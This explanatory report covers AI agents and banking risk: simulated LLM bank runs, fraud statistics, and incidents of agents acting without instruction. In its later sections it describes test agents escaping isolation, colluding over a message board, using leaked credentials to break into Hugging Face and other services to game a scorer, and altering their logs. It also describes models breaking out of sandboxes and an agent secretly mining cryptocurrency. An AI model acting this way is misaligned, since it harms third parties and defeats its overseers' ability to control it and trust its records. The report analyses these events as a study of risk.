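*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests whether language models would take part in a bank run. Its simulation, FRAIL, has fifteen AI agents with deposits at one bank. Over twelve rounds, each agent gives a probability that it will withdraw, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether it does. The bank pays from its cash first and then sells assets at a discount. It fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal, or if its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes.

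In the basic version, the agents cannot communicate. Each knows its own position and the bank's overall condition in the previous round. Nobody tells the agents to cause trouble, and the bank will survive if enough of them stay.

The bank collapsed in 27 of 35 runs (77%). The researchers ran seven leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, five times each. The bank failed every time with four of the models but survived 8 of 15 runs with the other three, so the choice of model seems to matter a great deal, although five runs per model is a small sample.

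Fu and colleagues also tested two other situations. In debt rollover, a borrower owes money to eight creditors whose loans fall due at different times, and each creditor chooses whether to demand repayment or wait. The borrower defaulted in 83% of the trials. In crowdfunding, fifteen backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs fourteen of them, and only 23% of the projects failed to launch. The difference fits the theory of bank runs. A depositor who leaves weakens the bank for everyone who stays, whereas a hesitant backer does little immediate damage because an unsuccessful project returns everyone's pledge.

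The researchers then tried three ways for agents to commit themselves to staying:

- The bank offers to pay depositors who promise not to leave, but they get the payment only if it survives.
- The bank asks depositors to sign an unpaid agreement, which they can leave with one round's notice.
- Depositors form their own coalition, whose members can see who has joined and how much money they have committed.

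All three improved the average result in every situation. The coalition worked best for bank runs, where it cut the failure rate from 77% to 26%, and for crowdfunding. The unpaid agreement worked best for debt rollover. Across the three situations, only about 30% of participants committed early when offered payment, compared with 57% under the unpaid agreement and 60% in the coalition. This may be partly because a bank's promise to pay is worth least when depositors doubt that the bank will survive.

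The most important factor was getting many agents to commit early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank and given others a reason to leave. This is encouraging because it suggests that how agents interact can matter as much as how capable they are. But the simulation enforces every commitment and does not let agents lie about what they have agreed to. A real coalition would need contracts, software that different banks and AI companies accept, and customers willing to lock up their money, even though people use checking accounts largely so that they can withdraw money whenever they like.

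The 77% is not a forecast. Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it could either survive or fail, because a bank that always survived would have taught them little. The simulation has no central bank or deposit insurer. Each depositor also holds a large share of the bank's funding, and all fifteen have to reconsider in every round. Most real depositors don't think about withdrawing their savings on a typical day, so the experiment removes the inertia that normally protects banks.

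All the depositors in each trial also used the same model, so the results cannot show whether a mixture of models would be safer. Nor can they show whether agents withdraw more readily than people in the same position. They do show that capable models can ruin a bank that would have survived if they had left their deposits in place, even though nobody asked them to harm it. Agents that each act sensibly therefore do not necessarily produce a stable system.

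### Why such a run may be unlikely

Four days after Slok's note, Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that the two main obstacles to such runs were technical hurdles and depositor inertia. The experts did not expect Muse or any other agent to move all consumers' deposits out of their banks soon.

This is a good answer to Slok's scenario, in which every household uses an agent. Banks can block agents from outside companies, and many of the agents that get in can only view balances. Some of the best-known AI services in finance still give advice rather than move money, and customers can ignore that advice just as they can ignore a bank's letters about better savings rates. Fu and colleagues mention an assistant from the Chinese company Ant Group that recommends investments to tens of millions of people, and a Credit Karma app in ChatGPT that suggests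 loans and cards.

It is a weaker answer to the danger of a run on a single bank. A bank can fail after losing only some of its deposits, even if other banks lose none. In the worked example, 26% of depositors were enough to make everyone else want to leave. Early adopters of agents may also hold more money than average or use the same online banks, so a small share of the population could control a large share of one bank's deposits.

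Inertia may also be less durable than it looks. A customer with an agent only has to make an effort once, when she sets it up and gives it permission, rather than every time she moves her money. After that, inertia works against the bank, because leaving the agent on is easier than turning it off. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, wrote that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature". That seems about right for the movement of deposits towards better rates. The case for an imminent run is much weaker, because a run would also require many agents to respond to the same bad news in the same way and to have permission to move the money immediately.

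### A slow drain or a sudden run

Much of the argument over agentic bank runs arises because people use the term for both a sudden run and a gradual movement of household money to accounts that pay more interest.

The difference for the bank is mostly how quickly depositors withdraw their money. Suppose borrowers in the earlier example repay $2 of their loans each month. With those repayments and its $10 of cash, the bank can pay out $50 over 20 months without selling any loans at a discount. It ends up much smaller, but it can still pay everyone. If the same 50 depositors leave in one afternoon, the bank has to sell $57.14 of loans to raise the other $40, and the depositors who stay have good reason to panic.

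Beliūnas points out that a drain would also leave most of the money in the banking system. He expects agents to threaten bank profits long before they threaten deposits. A bank with $1 billion in checking accounts pays about $1 million a year in interest at 0.1%, and would pay $33 million if it had to offer 3.3% to keep the money. It could survive the increase by charging borrowers more, lending less or cutting costs, though some banks would manage better than others.

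Deposits that move to a competitor may be safe there, but the bank that lost them still has to do without the money. The competitor could lend it back, and in calm conditions it might. In a run, it may be afraid to because, like the depositors, it fears the bank will fail. Deposit insurance gives a customer with a small balance little reason to flee a weak bank, but no reason to turn down a better rate elsewhere.

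A drain of deposits could still lead to a run. A bank that made long loans at low fixed rates cannot quickly charge existing borrowers more when depositors start to demand 3% or 4%. It may lose money for several quarters and have to publish the losses. An agent told only to find the best rate might already have moved its owner's money elsewhere. One told to protect its owner's savings could treat the losses as a sign that the bank is in trouble and move the money that day, and so could thousands of other agents that read the same financial results.

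## The view that ordinary fraud is the greater danger

Fraudsters take money from people every day, while a collapse of the banking system caused by AI is still hypothetical. People who hold this view think dramatic stories about rogue AI draw attention away from losses that are already happening. Events in April 2026 illustrate their point well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, the FBI published its annual internet crime figures on 6 April. Anthropic announced Mythos the next day, and finance ministers spent the following week discussing it.

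Later that month, Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, agreed in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* (2026) that attacks on bank systems were a serious threat but thought the focus on them was too narrow. Criminals can already defraud people with cheap, widely available AI tools, so they don't have to wait for a frontier model. They also don't have to break into a bank if they can persuade its customers to send the money. "Customers are not necessarily hacked," she wrote. "They are convinced." Because the customer did order the payment, the bank's safeguards against intruders do little to help.

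Another practical argument for putting fraud first is that officials know it will happen next year, and roughly how fraudsters will approach victims and how victims will pay. Officials can try a measure and see whether losses fall, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened. An hour spent on fraud is therefore more likely to save somebody's money.

Wagman calls fraud a parallel threat that is more immediate and deserves similar attention, but she does not call it the greater one. To make that claim, one has to compare the losses.

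### What victims and banks reported for 2025

People and businesses report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for about 85% of them. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments, mostly in crypto, and companies lost another $3 billion to criminals who used business email to trick them into sending payments.

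Account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of somebody's account, is the crime closest to the popular image of an emptied bank account. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of it, with losses of $359.7 million, less than 2% of the total. Even for this crime, the FBI warned the public about criminals who pose as the bank's support staff.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, keeps its own database. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), put reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports. This cannot simply be added to the FBI's figure, because the FBI is one of nearly 180 organisations that contribute data to the FTC's database.

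Most victims never complain to either agency. The FTC cites research that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Adjusting for underreporting, the agency estimated that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about unreported fraud. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives a law enforcement estimate that 2% to 6.7% of victims report, and the low end implies more than three times as many victims as the high end. Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who complain could also exaggerate the total, since someone who lost $100,000 may be more likely to complain than someone who lost $50.

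Banks and card companies supply the British figures, so these depend less on whether victims go to the police. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that members of the banking trade body counted £1.28 billion stolen in 4.06 million cases. A case is one card or account, so a person who loses money from two cards counts twice. The £1.28 billion includes money that banks later recovered, and the case count excludes failed attempts.

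Payment Expert (2026) breaks the British total into two parts. Unauthorised payments, mainly on cards, cost £703.4 million, down 5%. Payments that criminals tricked customers into making, the kind of fraud Wagman describes, cost £576.4 million, up 19%.

Losses are also changing differently in the two countries. British cases rose by 11% but losses by only 4%, so the average loss per case fell to about £315. In the US, the FTC attributes much of the growth in losses to a sharp rise in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. The idea that AI lets criminals take small sums from many more people therefore fits Britain better than the US.

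### How much of the fraud involves AI

In 2025, the FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. But the FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI as "AI related", so these figures are hard to interpret.

The label leaves out cases in which the victim never realised that software wrote the messages or imitated her grandson's voice. It can also include frauds that didn't use AI, such as selling shares in an imaginary AI trading robot. The FTC has brought cases against companies that made false claims about AI products and the money people could earn with them. The losses AI has caused could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million.

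Investment scams make up $632 million of the reported losses involving AI. The FBI compares this with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would also appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The average loss in complaints with the AI label is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the type of crime, since investment scams cause unusually large losses with or without AI. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss is about $145,000 with the label and $118,500 for the whole category, a gap of 22%. Even this smaller gap does not show that AI caused the larger losses.

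The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there are no earlier figures to compare with the labelled losses. Total losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use, and by 26% in 2025. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals cannot show whether it did.

The British figures fit poorly with the view that AI is transforming fraud. Cloned voices and well-written emails should be most useful to criminals who pretend to be a chief executive, a supplier or a bank. Yet UK Finance reports that losses from impersonation, fake invoices and "CEO fraud" fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from romance, investment and shopping scams reached record highs. UK Finance attributes the fall to prevention and customer education, though some criminals may have moved to scams that worked better.

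People who handle these cases also describe them in fairly restrained terms. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers a British system that lets customers pay from their bank accounts through other companies' services. Firms told its researchers that fraud was becoming more sophisticated "rather than changing fundamentally" and was growing broadly in line with the number of payments.

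### What AI does for a fraudster

AI's clearest effect on fraud is to reduce the labor it requires. A long investment or romance scam takes many hours of conversation, and the FBI describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do this work. AI can carry on thousands of conversations that each look different, in fluent language and with convincing photographs or voices.

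AI could increase fraud by making each attempt cheaper, even if people become no easier to fool. Suppose one approach in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $20,000, an average of $20 per approach. If each approach costs $50 in labour, the scam loses money, but if AI cuts the cost to $5, the criminal makes $15 per approach and has a reason to contact more people. At an industry panel covered in The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), a speaker named Kirkley said attackers used to think a person worth $20,000 was not worth the effort, but "now I can have an agent that goes after everyone."

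AI makes it cheaper to talk to victims, but the other limits on fraud remain. A criminal still needs somewhere to receive the money and a way to withdraw it before anyone freezes it. Victims have only so much to lose, and banks can also use AI to spot unusual payments.

Most forecasts come from companies that sell help against fraud. The consulting firm BCG, which advises banks, estimates that the cost of running scams could fall by 90% or more and that successful fraud could at least double. Its forecast depends on AI agents that can run a scam from the first message to the final payment without a person, which BCG said models could not quite do at the time. The forecast may prove right, but BCG has a business reason to tell banks that they have to act now.

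BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, says in its foreword to the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Losses across the industry rose by 4%. The two figures cover different firms and different kinds of fraud, but the gap is large enough to show that the number of attempts is a poor guide to how much money people lose.

Banks also have an interest in how people explain fraud. UK Finance stresses that 66% of the scams in which customers send the money themselves begin online, and it wants technology companies to help pay for prevention. That interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but vendors, consultants and banks all have something to gain when the public thinks of fraud as a technology problem.

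### How far Sacks's objection holds

The complaint about misplaced attention also applied to the coverage of AI agents in October. On the day of Mills's first report, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) announced in *Breaking news* that US banks were "taking hits from AI agents" and wondered which infrastructure might be attacked next. He mentioned the story alongside the break-in at Hugging Face and a hack of supermarket refrigerators in France. David Sacks had this kind of association in mind when he called it irresponsible to conflate user-authorised agents with cyberattacks.

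On the facts then public, Sacks was largely right. Banks told Mills that they had seen no rogue agent activity and no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money or accounts. The distinction also affects what banks should do, because they have to keep intruders out, whereas Sacks wanted them to let customers "grant, limit, and revoke access" for their own agents, with read-only access as an interim step. He was already sceptical of the wider alarm in May. Asianet Newsable's *AI not a 'doomsday device' in cybersecurity, says David Sacks* (2026) reports his argument that AI models would help people find and repair software flaws and so make systems harder to attack.

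A customer who lets an agent into her account has not approved everything it does there. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, made this point in Chicago in October, as Mills reported: "You're assuming they're going to act properly on your behalf and they may not." One executive also admitted that his bank struggled to tell which agents had permission, which weakens the banks' statement that they have seen no rogue agents. According to Digital Transactions, banks risk annoying honest customers if they block too many agents and approving payments they should have stopped if they block too few.

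The British fraud figures give another reason not to rely on consent alone, because customers themselves authorised the whole £576.4 million that they sent to criminals. A criminal could likewise deceive a customer's AI agent into making a payment from an account it was authorised to use. The customer may then have less legal protection than after an ordinary theft. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, has warned that the usual limit on a customer's liability may not apply when agents are involved.

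Sacks's objection is therefore valid against headlines that treat an agent's login as an attack, but it doesn't show that agents with permission are safe. His proposal for limits and read-only access suggests he doesn't think they are.

### A certain loss and a rare disaster

A simple way to compare fraud with a financial catastrophe is to multiply the cost of each by its probability. Suppose fraud is certain to cost $20 billion a year and a catastrophic attack would cost $1 trillion, a round number chosen only for the example. If the attack has a 2% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is also $20 billion a year. Fraud has the higher expected cost if the chance of an attack is below 2%.

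The break-even point depends heavily on which losses one counts as fraud.

| Annual fraud loss | Yearly chance of a $1 trillion event with the same expected cost |
|---|---|
| $893 million (FBI complaints that mention AI, 2025) | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100 |
| $20.9 billion (all losses reported to the FBI, 2025) | 2.1%, or about 1 in 48 |
| $195.9 billion (the FTC's high estimate, 2024) | 19.6%, or about 1 in 5 |

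If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, it is the greater danger on the first row and the lesser danger on the other two. The first row is more relevant to a debate about the harm that AI adds, though the FBI's label is a poor measure of that harm. Most of the $20.9 billion might have been lost without AI. Someone deciding how to spend money on protection instead needs to know how much loss the next dollar would prevent.

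Past fraud totals do not give the probability of the attack. They record a crime that happens thousands of times a day, and a rise from one year to the next is almost no evidence of whether somebody could disable several large banks at once. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. The FBI's complaint centre has existed for 25 years, and if the chance of a $1 trillion attack had been 2% in each of those years, there would still have been a 60% chance of seeing none. Most of those years also came before AI systems could find software flaws in large numbers, so they are a poor guide to the next ten. A better estimate would start from what attackers can do, which systems banks share and how quickly banks can restore them.

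Even with the right probability, an average doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. For example, a bank that earns $100 million a year before fraud and has $1 billion of capital can lose $20 million to fraud every year and still earn $80 million. If it instead faces a 2% chance each year of losing $1 billion, its average loss is the same, but the large loss would wipe it out. Its borrowers would then lose their lender, and other banks might lose money they had lent to it. The $1 billion doesn't include these further costs. A society can reasonably spend more to prevent such a shock than its average cost suggests.

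The same reasoning applies to the victims of fraud. Losses of $20.9 billion are spread out across the banking system, but a single retired person can lose everything. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to the FBI in 2025, an average of $38,500 per report, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000. Many will have no working years left in which to earn the money back. A regulator who looks only for dangers to the whole system would miss thousands of losses that ruin individuals.

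### How institutions rank the dangers

How an institution ranks these dangers depends a good deal on its job. The FTC puts fighting fraud at the core of its consumer protection work. Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, called cyber risk the most immediate concern. These statements do not conflict, because the FTC's concern is households and Bailey's is the financial system.

Surveys are also hard to use for comparing AI-enabled theft with ordinary fraud. The Bank of England asked respondents about risks to the UK financial system, so fraud is bound to look less important than it would in a survey of harm to customers. The Federal Reserve's survey figure for AI includes worries about AI investments, so it cannot be used to rank AI-enabled theft against ordinary fraud.

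Public warnings often treat cyberattacks as the greater threat. Axios described everyday AI fraud as a growing concern but attacks on infrastructure as the bigger threat. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* reported that when a television interviewer asked the Treasury secretary whether Americans need to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should." Going by the FBI's figures, Americans with bank accounts have more reason to worry about a scammer persuading them to send money than about a hack. Bank supervisors have been working on the cyber risk too, and the Dallas Fed has directed bankers to resources on frontier AI and cybersecurity that the Federal Reserve Board released on 2 September.

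The argument about distraction requires that fraud is being neglected, and none of this shows that it is. Congress held a hearing on scams two weeks before the Mythos announcement. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before. *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, from the trade publisher PYMNTS, cites a PYMNTS survey in which 68% of US financial institutions said they had increased spending on fraud detection. That figure does not show how much they spend or whether their cybersecurity budgets grew faster.

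Work on the two dangers also competes for money less than proponents of this view suggest. The same article describes a hypothetical wave of account takeovers that frightens customers who have lost nothing, and recommends better checks on who is ordering a payment. A bank that could reliably tell a customer from a criminal, and the customer's agent from someone else's, would lose less to everyday fraud and be better able to stop a larger attack on its customers' accounts.

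## Have AI systems broken into systems or moved money without instruction?

AI systems have broken into companies' computers without instruction, and at least one used its developer's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. None of these cases shows an AI system taking money from a bank account or crypto wallet on its own. The fraud figures from the FBI and UK Finance count crimes committed by people, so they are little help in judging what an AI system might do without being told to steal. Bank insiders, incident reports and controlled tests provide better evidence.

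### Agents in bank accounts

The Axios report of 22 October is the evidence most directly about money. Mills's unnamed sources said that customers had generally supplied the logins themselves and that some agents were "attempting to take actions that appear to be independent of user instructions".

The claim about logins is well supported. It came from people at or close to several large banks, and it fits what the banks have said and done publicly. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Mills that customers should never share passwords "with any person or thing", and several banks have started to block outside agents.

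The claim about independent action is much weaker. Mills worded it cautiously, and her report does not describe any transfers, give an amount or count the customers affected. The most specific behaviour it mentions is agents contacting call centres. If a customer tells her agent to "sort out that overdraft fee" and it phones the bank, she may be surprised, but the agent has arguably done what she asked.

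Anonymous sources can establish that people inside several banks are worried, and roughly what about, but not that an agent disobeyed its user, because the bank usually does not know what the user told the agent to do. The sources may also have had mixed motives. Banks stand to lose low-interest deposits to agents, so they have a commercial reason to describe outside agents as dangerous, but they have an equally good reason to assure customers that nothing has gone wrong.

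The banks publicly denied any rogue activity or hacks affecting customers' funds. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". These denials may not contradict her sources. If a bank uses "rogue" only for an agent that got in without the customer's permission, it would not count one that the customer let in and that later overstepped.

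A bank also has to recognise a rogue agent before it can report one, and at least one bank struggles to do so. Nobody has published the real detection rate, but if ten rogue agents had been active at a bank with a 10% chance of recognising each, the bank would have a 35% chance of missing all ten. If it had a 50% chance of recognising each, the chance of missing all ten would fall to about 0.1%.

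The statement about customers' funds is more convincing, because customers usually notice and complain when their savings disappear. The loss from a large theft by an AI system would therefore be hard to miss, though the bank might record it as ordinary fraud. Small losses could more easily go unnoticed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that AI systems can act against their developer's wishes comes from a test at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

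Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the attack to agents working on exercises they could not solve. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises could not be solved by the permitted method. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

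The agents soon worked out the correct answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some expected to find clues in data stored at Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon most of the agents then using the message board, about 700 in all, had joined the attack. They took credentials and some private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

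None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and money would not have helped them do so. OpenAI does not mention any attempt to take money.

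The attack still meets the strict definition of rogue behaviour, and it was more than a misunderstanding. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Another paused because its instructions did not cover harm to a real company. It resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. An agent with access to a bank account could make the same error if it accepted another agent's word that a payment had been approved.

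Some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to take part. At most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched joined in, but most of the others may never have come across the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

### The second company and other accounts

The agents had already broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. On 9 July, one of them was searching for ExploitGym solutions when it found the application, which ran a similar test. According to OpenAI, the agent took control of part of the application to check whether an earlier test run had left behind the solution it needed. It found nothing useful, but the agents then used the application as a base for further attacks.

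Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the break-in to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). He told Fortune (2026) that the customer's code had a security gap and that the agents had not breached Modal's own platform. This problem is familiar to banks, which can protect their own systems well and still have customers with weak security.

OpenAI later disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four outside services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reported that the models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. These uses fit the motive the investigators inferred. The models took what helped with the test and, as far as public reports show, did not look for anything to sell or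 spend.

### Would similar agents take money?

The incident gives some reason to think AI agents might move money without instruction. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials that could be useful to the group. Money is useful in much the same way, since an agent that needed more computing power or a dataset that was for sale could have a reason to spend funds that were not its own.

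The risk could be greater if the task involved money. The OpenAI agents pursued a passing score by means their developer had not allowed. If a company told an agent to increase an account's balance and judged it only by that balance, the agent could cheat in a similar way by taking someone else's money. This is an extrapolation, since the OpenAI agents had no such task.

The result also may not apply directly to consumer assistants, because OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products and had asked the models to break into software. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. About 95% of the attacking agents also came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available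 to the public.

Even after a 100-fold reduction, a widely used product could still misbehave. To use invented rates, an agent that went wrong in one of every 100 tasks without the safeguards would go wrong in one of every 10,000 with them, or 100 times in a million tasks. But everyday tasks such as paying a phone bill should give an agent far less reason to look for a way round the rules than an impossible hacking exercise does.

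Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. They had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and expected that they had missed others. Their conclusion about the motive is still credible, because the agents wrote about the scorer constantly, but it applies only to this incident.

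### Intrusions by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found similar behaviour. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth case in September.

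Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had not been trying to escape. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a company it believes is imaginary may be making a mistake rather than defying anyone, but the attack could do just as much harm. An agent could similarly empty a real bank account that it mistook for test data.

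The measured rate of this behaviour depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three intrusions, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no cases of that severity beyond the four already known, or one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little opportunity in them to break into outside systems. The lower rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with a browser and a bank password would behave.

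The fourth case was an intrusion in January 2026 that Anthropic did not find until August, even though it had complete records of what its model had done. A bank that sees only logins and payments has much less information, which is another reason to treat "we have seen none" as weak evidence about rogue agents.

Some milder cases come a little closer to money. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In another group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the earlier intrusions. Avoiding a fee can deprive somebody of income, but it does not take money they already have. The form submissions are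 perhaps more worrying for a bank, because a payment instruction is also a form that an agent can submit.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The case that sounds most like an AI system trying to make money comes from China. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about training an AI agent called ROME, briefly describes unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on Alibaba Cloud servers. Mining means using computers to do the calculations that maintain some blockchains, in return for new coins.

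Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a badly configured system or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, they compared the times with records of the agent's activity. The alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code, and its logs showed that it had started the actions that caused them. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

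The agent had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards an agent for successful results, and calls it an "instrumental" side effect. That explanation is incomplete, because mining would not obviously have helped with the programming tasks that make up much of the agent's training. The agent could have been reproducing something from its training data, with no aim of getting richer.

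The account does not report how much the agent mined or whose wallet would have received the coins. Without knowing whose wallet it was, nobody outside the team can tell whether the agent controlled the proceeds or whether they would have gone to a stranger whose address appeared in copied code. The developer lost computing time. The agent misused the developer's property in a way that could have produced money, but it did not take existing funds from an account.

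The episode shows that an AI system can begin a financially valuable activity without being asked, and that the people responsible can easily blame somebody else at first. The researchers identified the agent because they had both the firewall's alerts and the agent's own logs. In a dispute over a bank payment, the bank would typically have the equivalent of the alerts, and the company running the agent would have the logs.

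### What controlled tests measure

Incidents show that something can happen, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it happens. In controlled tests, researchers can put many copies of a model in the same situation and count how many do it.

In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be closed off from everything else, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

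The fall suggests that developers can substantially reduce this behaviour from one model to the next. But people use these models repeatedly, and at a rate of 3.1%, a model would have a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once in 100 independent scenarios of the same kind. Everyday use should present fewer opportunities for it, since Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox.

The test also differs from a real theft in most of the ways that matter. It counts using a file together with using a password, and no real person could have lost savings. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be too low.

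Some tests measure whether a model is able to acquire resources. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, included tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself and keep running without human help, such as obtaining money and computing power. Models at the time could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with the identity checks that financial firms use. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor measure of what current models can do.

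Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model was likely to steal, because testers instruct it to try. Anthropic's sandbox test measures how readily a model oversteps without being asked, but not whether it could get a payment through a bank's checks.

### What a confirmed theft would have to show

Suppose $900 leaves a customer's account at three in the morning. The password was correct, and the money went to somebody she had never paid before. She may have asked her AI agent to make the payment and forgotten. The agent may have misread an invoice, or a criminal may have tricked it. A criminal may have stolen her password and used no AI. Or the agent may have taken the money knowing she did not want it to. The bank's ledger could look the same in every case.

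To confirm the last explanation, investigators would first need to match the payment to a particular action in the agent's logs. To rule out an order from a person, they would then need everything the agent had read before it acted, including its developer's standing instructions and any messages or web pages. The agent's reasoning might show whether it had identified the payment as forbidden or made it by mistake.

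Investigators would also have to trace the money. If it went to an account controlled by a known fraudster, misuse would be the more likely explanation. If the agent spent it on computing power for itself and nobody else benefited, the case for autonomous theft would be much stronger. The same applies to crypto, though investigators might see which wallet received the coins without knowing who held its key.

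The parties could not be left to settle this themselves, because a customer who wants a refund has a reason to deny that she approved the payment, and the agent's developer has a reason to say that she did. An agent's logs are not always reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, though the changes they noticed were obviously trials.

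METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, the researchers would find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something worse under other conditions. They would also look for the cause in the model's training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

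Few victims could expect an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face attack, which took six days and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing that OpenAI provided free. Nobody will spend that much to explain a missing $900. A bank would probably refund the customer or refuse her claim, record the payment as fraud or a dispute, and close the case. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no AI system has carried out a huge and conspicuous theft on its own, but much weaker evidence that none has ever taken a small sum.

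## Which bank safeguards would have to fail

An AI system that tried to steal $900 from a bank account would first have to log in. It would then have to get the payment past the bank's limits and fraud checks, and move the money out of reach before anyone recalled it. Even then, the customer would lose nothing if her bank had to refund her. Banks and lawmakers built these protections with human thieves in mind, and most of them work about as well against a machine, but much less well against an agent that the customer herself gave access to her account.

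### Login checks

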